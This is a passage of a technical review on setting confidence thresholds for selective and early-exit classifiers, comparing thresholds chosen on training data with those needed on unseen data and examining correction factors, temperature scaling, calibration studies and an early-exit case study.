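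Their remedy was to use unlabelled held-out examples instead. With *n* of them, the true coverage is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and 95% probability, that is 4.3 percentage points. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a smaller figure for the typical error, about $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$ for a target coverage *c*, or 1.3 points here. An engineer who can collect unlabelled inputs, for example by running the system for a while, therefore has little need for a correction factor for coverage.

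### Why the two corrections point in opposite directions

Confidences are lower on unseen examples, so the coverage threshold has to fall. Predictions with the same confidence are also right less often, so the accuracy threshold has to rise.

If the unseen examples in this invented case had the lower confidences but kept the training accuracy within each group, 97.4% of all their predictions would be right, and the accuracy threshold of 0.6 would need no correction. If they kept the training confidences but had the lower accuracy within each group, the coverage threshold of 0.9 would need no correction, but the accuracy threshold would still have to rise to 0.9. An engineer therefore could not work out the correction for an accuracy target from the confidence gap alone, even with an exact measurement of it.

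The directions hold beyond this example, under fairly mild conditions. Suppose accuracy among accepted cases is lower on unseen data than on training data at every threshold. Then any threshold that meets the accuracy target on unseen data also meets it on training data. The lowest such threshold on training data therefore can't be higher than the lowest on unseen data, so the factor is at least 1. For a coverage target, suppose every threshold accepts a smaller share of unseen examples than of training examples. Then the threshold has to stay the same or fall, so the factor is at most 1.

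The condition for coverage can fail. Geifman and El-Yaniv also trained networks with a separate output for accepting or rejecting each prediction, one network for each target coverage. The network trained for 70% coverage accepted 77.3% of test images, so it would need a higher threshold to reach its target. The one trained for 95% accepted 91.0% and would need a lower threshold.

In the invented example, using the wrong factor makes either threshold useless. Multiplying the coverage threshold of 0.9 by 1.5 gives 1.35, so the system accepts nothing. Multiplying the accuracy threshold of 0.6 by 0.89 gives 0.53, and the system still accepts everything.

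Even for one kind of goal, the factor changes with the target:

| Goal | Threshold chosen on training data | Threshold needed on unseen data | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At least 90% accuracy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| At least 95% accuracy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| At least 97% accuracy | 0.6 | none | none |
| Accept at least 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Accept at least 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
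| Accept at least 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 |

The factors for accuracy also depend on an arbitrary choice of starting threshold, because the training data barely determine it. Any threshold below 0.65 accepts all the training examples, so the engineer could just as well have started from 0.5, and the factor for 95% accuracy would then be 1.8. *A visualization method for data domain changes in CNN networks* (2024) shows a real classifier with this problem. Its training scores separate the two classes so widely that any threshold in the gap works equally well on the training set, but some of those thresholds do poorly on the test set.

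### Thresholds outside the possible range

Confidence cannot exceed 1, and it also has a lower limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{z_j - z_{\text{top}}}}.$$

No term in the sum can exceed 1, because no logit is larger than the top one. With *K* classes the sum has *K* − 1 terms, so the confidence is at least 1/*K*, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten.

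Outside this range, a threshold treats every input the same way. A factor of 1.5 raises any threshold above 2/3 to more than 1, so the system rejects every input. Sponner and colleagues tried factors of 2/3 and 1/2 in their early-exit system, and low factors like these can cause the opposite problem. With two classes, a factor of 1/2 lowers every threshold to 0.5 or less, so the system accepts every input apart from exact ties. With ten classes, the same factor lowers a threshold of 0.9 to 0.45, and the system can still reject some doubtful inputs. A factor that worked on one task may therefore be useless on another with fewer classes.

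Multiplying the threshold also has very uneven effects inside the range. With two classes, a 5% increase in a threshold of 0.6 adds 0.13 to the difference between the two logits that an input needs for acceptance. The same percentage increase adds 0.65 at a threshold of 0.9 and 3.0 at 0.95. Heavily trained networks often have most of their confidences close to 1, so a small change in the factor could switch such a system from accepting most inputs to accepting hardly any.

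### Scaling the logits instead

Dividing the logits by a temperature never produces an impossible confidence. Mattei and Loureiro note that the probabilities only approach equality as the temperature grows without limit.

With two classes, a temperature of *T* has the same effect as moving the threshold from τ to

$$\tau' = \frac{\tau^T}{\tau^T + (1-\tau)^T}.$$

A single temperature therefore amounts to a different factor at each threshold:

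| Original threshold | Multiplied by 1.1 | Equivalent threshold for T = 2 | Factor this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.692 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.941 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.988 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.089 | 0.9999 | 1.01 |

Near 0.9 the two methods almost agree. At 0.99 multiplication gives an impossible threshold, while the temperature gives a strict but possible one.

Scaling the logits helps most when the engineer has fixed the threshold in advance, for instance at 0.8 because a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss. If the engineer scales the logits first and then chooses the threshold on the scaled training confidences, the threshold moves with the scores. If the invented classifier has two classes, the coverage threshold still accepts the 800 most confident training examples and only 60% of new cases.

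Keeping the old threshold of 0.9 is worse. A temperature of 2 lowers the top group's confidence from 0.95 to 0.81, so the system accepts nothing. A temperature above 1 is the standard remedy for overconfidence, but with a fixed threshold it reduces coverage, which in this example was already too low.

Some engineers adjust the threshold because they can't reliably adjust the scores. *Robust Quantum Dots Charge Autotuning Using Neural Network Uncertainty* (2024) describes networks that look for lines in measurements of quantum-computing devices. Some networks made so few errors on the validation images that ordinary calibration was unreliable. The researchers instead searched for the threshold that best balanced the errors above it against the number of predictions below it. Few errors also make the threshold uncertain, but the researchers needed only one number rather than accurate probabilities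 over the whole range.

### What moving a threshold cannot change

On unseen data, the invented classifier can accept 60% of cases with 95% accuracy or 80% with 91.3% accuracy. No correction factor can make it accept 80% with 95% accuracy, because a correction factor only moves the threshold, which sets how far down the classifier's ranking the system accepts cases.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how good the ranking is by comparing it with a perfect one, which puts every right prediction before every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 85% of the time could accept 85% of cases without an error. At 80% coverage, the invented classifier's accuracy on the cases it accepts is nearly 9 percentage points below that ideal. Rabanser and Papernot point out that an adjustment can't reduce this shortfall if it keeps the scores in the same order, because the classifier still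 accepts the same cases at a given coverage.

Temperature scaling with three or more classes can change the order, as Rabanser and Papernot show with two inputs:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For the first input, two other classes score moderately close to the predicted class. For the second, one scores very close and the other scores far lower. A high temperature brings all the scores closer together, which lowers the classifier's confidence more on the first input.

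Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to matter little because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, since the order can stay reversed at every temperature beyond the crossing point. But their experiments support the conclusion. For three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration and left the shortfall from perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, but it requires training four more networks, which takes much more computation than applying a correction factor.

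In an early-exit network, the threshold also determines which classifier produces the answer, so changing it can change the predictions. The effect is also harder to foresee than with a single classifier.

### What training confidences leave out

Suppose a classifier gets every training example right. Accuracy among the accepted training examples is then 100% at every threshold, so the rule for accuracy always picks the lowest available threshold, no matter how the classifier performs on new data.

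*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) starts from the finding that deep networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly and still do very poorly on held-out data. Two networks for ten classes, one trained on true labels and the other on random labels, might both have confidence close to 1 on every training example. The first might be right on 93% of new images and the second on 10%. If the target is 90% accuracy, the first network can accept every prediction, but no threshold is useful for the second. A formula based only on training confidences would give both networks the same correction factor.

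*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general result. If a family of models can fit any labelling of at least twice as many inputs as the training set contains, no method can reliably estimate the error on new data to within much less than 12.5 percentage points from the training set and the fitted model alone. Every method must fail to do so for a sizeable share of the possible combinations of training algorithm and data source.

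Many of those data sources probably look nothing like photographs or speech, so the theorem doesn't rule out good estimates for ordinary tasks. It does mean a good estimate needs either a validation set or an assumption about the data or the training algorithm. Statisticians make such assumptions when they compute shrinkage factors for regression from the training data.

Training data may be more informative when combined with results from other networks. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* measures how far training examples lie from the decision boundary at several layers of a network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these distances correlate very strongly with the generalization gap. Output confidences alone contain much less information than these distances, and finding the correlation required measuring the networks' error on unseen data. The correlation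 also concerns overall error, whereas a correction factor depends on the errors above a particular threshold.

Reusing another network's threshold is risky. *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network output layer* (Taha, Hennig and Knoth, 2022) compared a text model and an image model that both scored 0.92 on the F-measure, a common measure of accuracy. The confidence score was the difference between the two largest logits, divided by the absolute value of their sum. To let through 10% of the errors, the text model needed a threshold of 0.99 and the image model needed 0.78. Correction factors might transfer between networks better than thresholds do, but testing this would require measuring many networks on both training and unseen data.

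## Experiments that compare training data with unseen data

Most calibration studies report confidence on test examples only, so they can't show how far a threshold chosen on training data would be off. Carrell and colleagues measured ECE on both training and test images, at many points during training and for several kinds of network. Their analysis starts from an inequality that always holds:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

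The last term is the calibration generalization gap. For example, a network with an ECE of 0.01 on its training set and 0.08 on a test set has a gap of 0.07. The inequality is trivial, but it let the researchers study a network's calibration on its training examples separately from how much worse its calibration is on new ones.

### Fixed images and fresh images

Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they used CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced its 5 million training images and 1 million test images, and a large classifier labelled them. In the main experiments, the networks only distinguished cars from trucks.

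Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, while others trained on a million images, each seen once. Both groups therefore had the same amount of training, and the main difference was whether images were repeated. The networks included several convolutional designs (ResNet, DenseNet, AlexNet and plain deep ones), as well as the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which don't rely on convolutions. The researchers left out data augmentation so that the networks could easily fit the 10,000 repeated images.

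They followed one small vision transformer as it trained on the fixed images. Before batch 1,000, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though it got more than 20% of the test images wrong. The test ECE began to rise after batch 608. By batch 992, most confidences were 0.9 or higher, and the test ECE was still rising while the test error fell. By batch 4,032, the network had reached the end state described earlier, with a training ECE near zero and a test ECE close to its test error.

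With fresh images, the test ECE followed almost the same path until about batch 500, then fell to zero along with the training ECE. The network was well calibrated even while it was still quite inaccurate, with a test ECE of at most 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Across eight networks trained on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, the final test ECE rose almost linearly with the test error.

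Carrell and colleagues conclude that networks trained with cross-entropy have a training expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero in most settings, and that the gap between training and test ECE is no larger than the gap between training and test error. The second claim held throughout training for every design they tested, and a ten-class version of the experiment with 25,000 fixed images gave similar results. They call both claims informal because they can't yet define "most settings" or "close to zero", and they say that neither claim is universally true.

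Morosini and colleagues later found an exception to Claim 1 when they trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Its training ECE started low, rose and then fell, whichever optimiser they used. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the ECE rose and stayed high. Claim 1 is therefore most reliable at the end of training with cross-entropy, which is also when engineers choose thresholds.

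If both claims hold, a network trained only on fresh data should need almost no correction, because its generalization gap is close to zero and its training and test ECE should be nearly equal. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) suggests that, for a model that generalizes well, ECE measured on the training set may be closer to the true calibration error than ECE measured on a test set. However, an engineer who had too few labelled examples to set any aside for calibration has probably trained on each one many times.

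### How the confidence gap relates to overconfidence

These experiments measured ECE, not the confidence gap, but simple arithmetic connects the two. Write *c* for mean confidence and *a* for accuracy. Then

$$c_{\text{train}} - c_{\text{test}} = (a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}) + (c_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{train}}) - (c_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{test}}).$$

If the network is calibrated on its training set, the middle term is about zero. The confidence gap is then the generalization gap minus the overconfidence on unseen data. Network A, the invented example, has a training accuracy of 0.99 and a test accuracy of 0.85, so its generalization gap is 0.14. Its overconfidence on unseen data is 0.08, which leaves a confidence gap of 0.06.

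At the end of training, the vision transformer's overconfidence was nearly as large as its generalization gap, so its confidence gap must have been close to zero. The model was almost certain about both training and unseen data. The confidence gap also narrowed in the earlier example of growing margins. A coverage threshold can still fail when the gap is this small. If most training confidences are above 0.9999 and most test confidences are around 0.999, the means hardly differ, but a threshold of 0.9999 would reject most new inputs.

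Networks in ordinary use don't usually reach this extreme. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained the same design, a 50-layer ResNet, on three image collections:

| Collection | Test error | Test ECE | Smallest confidence gap if training confidence is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 9.2% | 14.1 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.6% | 5.5% | 30.0 points |

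The last column is calculated from the other two, not measured. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so if the training confidence is 1, it exceeds the test confidence by at least the test error minus the test ECE. Regularization may keep the training confidence below 1 and make this gap smaller. Even so, the calculation suggests that the same design can have very different confidence gaps on different data, and that the gap need not be largest where the ECE is largest.

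Privacy researchers have noticed the same trade-off between overconfidence and the confidence gap. As a classifier gets better at giving low confidence to unfamiliar inputs, its confidence scores reveal more about what it was trained on. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) argues that modern networks are so confident on unseen inputs that high confidence is poor evidence that an input was in the training set. The researchers used a generative model to produce a potentially unlimited supply of images that membership inference attacks wrongly identified as training data.

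### Depth, width and architecture

Earlier research looked for the causes of overconfidence in network design. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

To find out why, they varied depth, width, weight decay and batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier. They found the effects of size and weight decay described earlier, and also that batch normalization made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate.

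Their most informative result for thresholds comes from tracking a 110-layer network during training. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, the test loss fell and then rose, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Many engineers stop training at the lowest validation error, so they may choose a point where the confidences are already inflated.

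In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. On ImageNet, the vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, the larger models still had a somewhat higher expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling, but they also made fewer classification errors.

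Pretraining on more data didn't explain the difference. BiT, a family of ResNets, came in versions pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For the smallest BiT model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively, although accuracy rose with more data. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect, by process of elimination, that the architecture itself matters.

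More pretraining data improved BiT's test accuracy, so it probably narrowed the generalization gap, yet the ECE stayed the same. This doesn't contradict Claim 2, since Carrell and colleagues only claim an upper limit, but it means that the generalization gap can't be used to predict the ECE accurately.

Some apparent differences between designs also come from the training recipe or the measurement. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was strongly underconfident, and it was the only family trained with label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with a lower value. For the BiT models, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE could either rise or fall as the error rate increased, depending on the number of groups used to calculate ECE.

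For a system that abstains, accuracy may matter more than these differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models, one of which had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. That model had the lower total cost at every abstention rate up to 70%. But they measured all 180 of their models only on held-out images, and Guo and colleagues had done the same with theirs, so neither study shows how confident the models were on their training data.

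### Training with and without an example

The most direct way to measure the effect of training on an example is to train networks with and without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) did this for every training image in three datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorization score is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly when the image is in its training set, minus the same probability when it isn't. The score resembles the influence of an example's own label, but it counts correct predictions instead of measuring confidence.

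Leaving out one image at a time would have required millions of training runs for a collection of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so about 70% of the networks had trained on any given image and the rest had not. They then computed all the scores from the same set of networks, 2,000 for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100.

Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were odd, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored at least 0.3, and 36% of the CIFAR-100 images (18,099 of 50,000) scored above 0.25. Few images in MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, had high scores.

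The average score is the networks' generalization gap, but individual scores vary widely. The networks trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 classified 72.3% of the test images correctly, so if they fitted nearly all their training images, the average score was about 0.28. Many typical images, however, had scores near zero. A correction factor makes the same adjustment for every image, so it may be roughly right for thresholds where easy and hard images are mixed in the usual proportions, and quite wrong for others.

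Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random 70% of the images. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25 instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed hardly any of its influence. An engineer who estimated the confidence gap this way would probably conclude there was almost none.

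The scores were similar for four convolutional designs, and the differences between designs matched their differences in accuracy. Measurements on one network might therefore help to correct another of similar accuracy trained on the same data. The test sets may make the gap look too small, because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates and some of its "unseen" test images are almost copies of training images.

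Membership-inference studies have made similar comparisons using confidence itself. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) relies on the observation that models tend to give an example's true label more confidence if they were trained on that example. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes how entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more classes, is usually higher on test data than on training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) notes that examples with a lower loss are more likely to be training examples, but only on average. These observations confirm the direction of the confidence gap, though Hintersdorf and colleagues' results suggest that it may be very small.

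If each example's influence causes the gap, limiting that influence should narrow it. Differentially private training does so by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and compared accuracy on training and test images:

| Group | Training images | Standard training (training / test) | Private training (training / test) |
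|---|---|---|---|
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 100% / 97% | 96% / 98% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 100% / 80% | 80% / 74% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 99% / 42% | 41% / 29% |

Private training cut the generalization gap for blond men from 57 percentage points to 12, but mainly by making the network worse on its training images. Sampling rare groups more often during private training gave better results, with 96% accuracy on training images of blond men and 85% on test images. Standard training made the network almost perfect on the training images of every group, so the training set could not be used to detect that a threshold might be safe for one group and useless for another.

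Kulynych and colleagues also prove a version of the result for calibration. Suppose a training method keeps the average of every measure that ranges from 0 to 1 within δ of each other on training data and new data. The expected difference between training and test ECE is then at most δ divided by the width of the confidence groups. With ten groups, a δ of 0.005 limits the expected difference to 0.05. Only training with extremely strict privacy provides such a small δ, so the theorem is unlikely to help with an ordinary network.

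### Fine-tuned language models

Base language models, which have only been through pretraining, are somewhat like the networks trained on fresh images, since developers usually repeat most of the training text few times or not at all. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and says that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether the chat format caused the worse calibration, and found that instruction-tuned models remained significantly worse calibrated than base models regardless of format.

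Repetition is only one possible reason, because post-training also changes the goal, for example by rewarding answers that people like. Experiments that follow one model through fine-tuning give better evidence, because the goal stays the same. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions. Its validation ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They found the same in a vision transformer and in their 50-layer ResNet, whose ECE on CIFAR-10 was lowest around epoch 60 of 200. Later in training, the ResNet was nearly as confident on many of the images it had been unsure of at epoch 60 as it was on the easy ones.

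*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning's effect on calibration depends on what the model already knows. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on different mixtures of questions it could already answer and questions it couldn't. When most of the questions were familiar, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. When the questions were unfamiliar, accuracy and confidence rose together. Adding even one familiar question for every four unfamiliar ones made calibration worse. The same model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps, could therefore need different corrections depending on its training data.

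The right correction may also change quickly during fine-tuning, so a factor fitted after one epoch might fail after the next. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and measured how useful their confidence scores were after each one. This measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The paper also compared several ways to compute confidence, and the one that worked best early in training was not always the best later.

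### Fitting the same answers twice

Some developers train language models on the models' own answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, used this practice to isolate the effect of repetition. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 questions, trained on its own answers for two epochs, and then answered the same questions again.

In theory, a model need not become more confident when it trains on its own answers. As shown earlier, the cross-entropy gradient for each logit is $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$. If the answer *y* is a random draw from the model's own probabilities, it equals *k* with probability $p_k$, so the indicator averages $p_k$ and the gradient averages zero. On a second pass, the gradient no longer averages zero, because the model has already moved towards the stored answer, which is no longer a random draw from its current probabilities.

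The usual way of sampling answers also breaks the cancellation. At each step, it drops the least likely tokens (words or parts of words), which here together hold up to 5% of the total probability, so it always chooses a token with a probability of at least 0.95. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds.

Sumit and colleagues removed these two causes separately and together. They measured the fraction of the entropy in the model's answers that remained after each round, where 1 means that the answers became no more predictable. They also tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training pool. Its mean confidence on these was originally 96%, but it got only 57% right, so they first calibrated it with a temperature of about 10.5 and kept that temperature fixed.

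| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All answers twice, usual sampling | 0.795 | +0.049 |
| All answers twice, full sampling* | 0.856 | +0.026 |
| Half the answers twice, usual sampling | 0.881 | −0.003 |
| All answers once, usual sampling | 0.944 | −0.017 |
| All answers once, full sampling* | 1.003 | −0.073 |

*One run only; the other rows average three.

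Training on half the answers twice takes as many steps as training on all of them once, but less entropy remained afterward, so repetition has an effect beyond that of the amount of training. In the last row, the answers became no more predictable, yet confidence on the multiple-choice questions fell below accuracy, so an engineer couldn't safely infer confidence on one task from entropy on another.

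Accuracy hardly changed under standard training, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of test questions with the highest confidence. A system that accepted only that fifth would be wrong on 20% of the accepted answers instead of 13%, and resetting the threshold to accept the same share of questions wouldn't help. The comparison of training methods rests on this one small model, and the study doesn't compare confidence on training questions with confidence on new questions of the same kind. It does show that a single extra pass over the data can noticeably change confidence on unseen questions.

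### The gap in an untested model

These experiments suggest that the confidence problem is likely to be worse when a small training set is repeated than when fresh data is used, and worse for rare kinds of input than for common ones. They don't show how large the problem will be for a particular model. In the equation for the confidence gap, the training confidence and accuracy come from the training set. The mean confidence on unseen data could come from unlabelled new inputs, but measuring accuracy on unseen data requires labels.

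The upper limit in Claim 2 still requires labels, because it depends on the test error. Borrowing a number from a similar model is also uncertain, even when the models differ only in the amount of training data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a text classifier on different shares of the same LLM-labelled data and refitted its temperatures on held-back examples each time. The ECE was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth. Confidence still exceeded accuracy by 6.6 points with all the data, compared with 4.8 points with 5% of it. Retraining with a different random seed changed the ECE by about as much as changing the amount of data did.

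## An early-exit system that multiplies its thresholds by a correction factor

Few researchers have multiplied thresholds chosen on training data by a correction factor and counted the errors on new data. Sponner and colleagues did this in a March 2024 preprint. The factor is only a fallback in their early-exit software, and testing it was a small part of a project mainly about saving computation and energy.

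### Adding exits to a trained network

The user gives the software a trained network, labelled data, a limit on the worst-case delay and a rough description of the processors that will run the network. A smartwatch, for example, might have a slow processor that is always on and a faster one that turns on for doubtful inputs. The software allows at most one classifier per processor, including the original classifier at the end.

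The software starts by listing the places where an exit could go. ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, has 74 of them. Sponner and colleagues tested the software with this network on three processors, so it could add at most two exits. That allows one design with no exits, 74 with one exit and 74 × 73/2 = 2,701 with two, or 2,776 in total.

The software trains each exit once, with the original network's weights frozen, and reuses it in every design that contains that exit. The search took at most 9.4 hours, whereas training every design separately would have taken an estimated 87 days on a laptop processor. Each exit copies the structure of the original final classifier but works on a heavily reduced version of the features. As a result, the exits add less than 0.5% to the network's computation, but those in the first half of the network are weak classifiers.

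Freezing the original network's weights doesn't remove the confidence gap. The network has already learned from the training images, so its later layers may separate them more cleanly than new images. An exit attached to those layers can be much more confident on training images, even if the exit has had little training. Features near the input are usually more general, and the gap there is probably smaller. A single correction factor adjusts the thresholds of early and late exits by the same percentage.

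### Searching for thresholds

For every exit, the software tries 13 thresholds on the calibration set and estimates their effects on accuracy and computation. A design with two exits has 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of thresholds, and all the designs together have roughly 450,000 combinations.

For each design, the software chooses thresholds by solving a shortest-path problem. It builds a graph of 28 nodes, with one for the start, 13 for the first exit, 13 for the second and one for the final classifier. Each route from the start to the final classifier passes through one node per exit, and that node sets the exit's threshold. Every step has a score that combines its effects on computation and accuracy, and the route with the lowest total score gives the thresholds. The software finds this route with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which works even when some scores are negative. It then compares the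 designs, each with its best thresholds, and returns the one with the lowest score.

The user can choose how to weigh savings in computation against losses of accuracy. For a speech-recognition test, Sponner and colleagues gave savings a weight of 0.9 and accuracy 0.1. The goal is therefore to balance the two, not to reach a fixed coverage or accuracy.

To reuse the measurements, the software assumes that the exits' predictions are uncorrelated. Suppose one exit comes after 30% of the computation and accepts 40% of images, and a second comes after 60% and would accept half of all images. If the second exit also accepts half of the images that reach it, 40% of images stop at the first exit, 30% at the second and 30% at the end. The average computation is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1, or 60% of a full pass. But the images that reach the second exit are the ones that were difficult for the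 first, and many of them are probably difficult for the second too. If the second exit accepts only 30% of them, the average computation rises to 64.8%.

This error also occurs with held-out data, so a factor that makes a system work well may be compensating for the assumption about the exits as well as the confidence gap.

### Falling back to the training set

If there is no calibration set, the software runs the same search on the training set. Sponner and colleagues expect the resulting thresholds to be "overly optimistic", and the correction factor is meant to compensate.

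The correction factors tested in the paper lower the thresholds, which suits a coverage goal but not an accuracy goal. When the goal is a trade-off, it is harder to predict whether to raise or lower the thresholds, because that depends on the final classifier as well as the exit.

Suppose that, at a certain confidence, the exit is right on 97% of the training images and the final classifier is right on all of them. Stopping early then lowers accuracy on those images by 3 points. On new images with the same confidence, the exit might be right 80% of the time and the final classifier 90%. Stopping early would lower accuracy by 10 points, so the threshold should be higher. If the final classifier were right only 82% of the time, stopping early would lower accuracy by 2 points, and the threshold could be lower. If the original network gets almost every training image right, we can't use the training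 set to determine which case applies.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Sponner and colleagues compared the fallback to using a calibration set on the two CIFAR image collections. For the calibrated systems, they held out 20% of the training images. For the fallback, they took pretrained networks from a public repository, chose thresholds on the training images and tried correction factors of 1 (no correction), 2/3 and 1/2. The changes below are relative to the same network before conversion.

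| Images | Thresholds | Accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in operations | Images exiting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training set, factor 1 | 92.81% | −1.18 | −11.3% | 36.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training set, factor 2/3 | 86.00% | −7.99 | −36.99% | 86.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training set, factor 1/2 | 72.72% | −21.25 | −58.75% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration set | 92.66% | −0.32 | −7.75% | 31.16% |
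| CIFAR-100 | Training set, factor 1 | 72.56% | +0.02 | −0.43% | 13.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training set, factor 2/3 | 72.49% | −0.05 | −2.61% | 61.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training set, factor 1/2 | 71.85% | −0.69 | −4.47% | 74.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | Calibration set | 70.48% | +0.65 | −0.13% | 0.33% |

On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected thresholds came closer to the result with a calibration set than either corrected version did. The preprint's abstract reports a saving of "up to" 58.75% on CIFAR-10 without giving the accuracy. The system with that saving used a factor of 1/2 and lost 21 points of accuracy.

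The uncorrected system also let more images exit early than the calibrated one, 37% against 31%, so matching the calibrated system would probably require higher thresholds, and thus a factor above 1. The same is true on CIFAR-100, where the shares were 13.69% and 0.33%. This is only a rough guide, because the exits may have been in different places. Sponner and colleagues did not try a factor above 1.

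One of the CIFAR-10 figures may be a misprint, because 36.99% appears both as the saving for a factor of 2/3 and as the share of images exiting early for a factor of 1. The saving is correct, since the average fell from about 359 million operations to 226 million, so any copying error is in the share of images. The uncorrected system still saved more computation than the calibrated one, which also suggests that its exits were less strict.

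Lowering the factor from 2/3 to 1/2 made another 8.4% of images exit early, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points. Even if every additional early exit had turned a right answer into a wrong one, that would explain only 8.4 points. If the two systems used the same network, the rest of the drop must come from images that were already exiting early and now stopped at an earlier, less accurate exit. Consistent with this, an image that exited early skipped about 43% of the computation with a factor of 2/3 and about 62% with a factor of 1/2.

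The results look much better on CIFAR-100, where a factor of 2/3 raised the share of images exiting early from 14% to 62% and lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points compared with no correction. But an early exit skipped at most about 7% of the network on average. This bound comes from dividing the total saving by the share of images that exited early and allowing for the computation in the exits themselves. Exits this late usually give the same answer as the final classifier, so even a badly chosen threshold would reduce accuracy very little.

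The small savings in operations didn't make these systems faster. Compared with running the original network on the test board's graphics processor, the average time per image rose by 20% with no correction, 11% with a factor of 2/3 and 8% with a factor of 1/2. Splitting the network across processors probably added more time than the skipped operations saved. The calibrated system was 2% faster than the original, even though almost no images exited early.

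### Whether the factor is a "viable alternative"

Sponner and colleagues conclude that a correction factor and the training set "can be a viable alternative to a calibration set", particularly when no calibration set is available. They acknowledge that the calibrated systems lost the least accuracy. The corrected systems saved more computation, so the conclusion depends partly on how much accuracy a user would give up for that saving.

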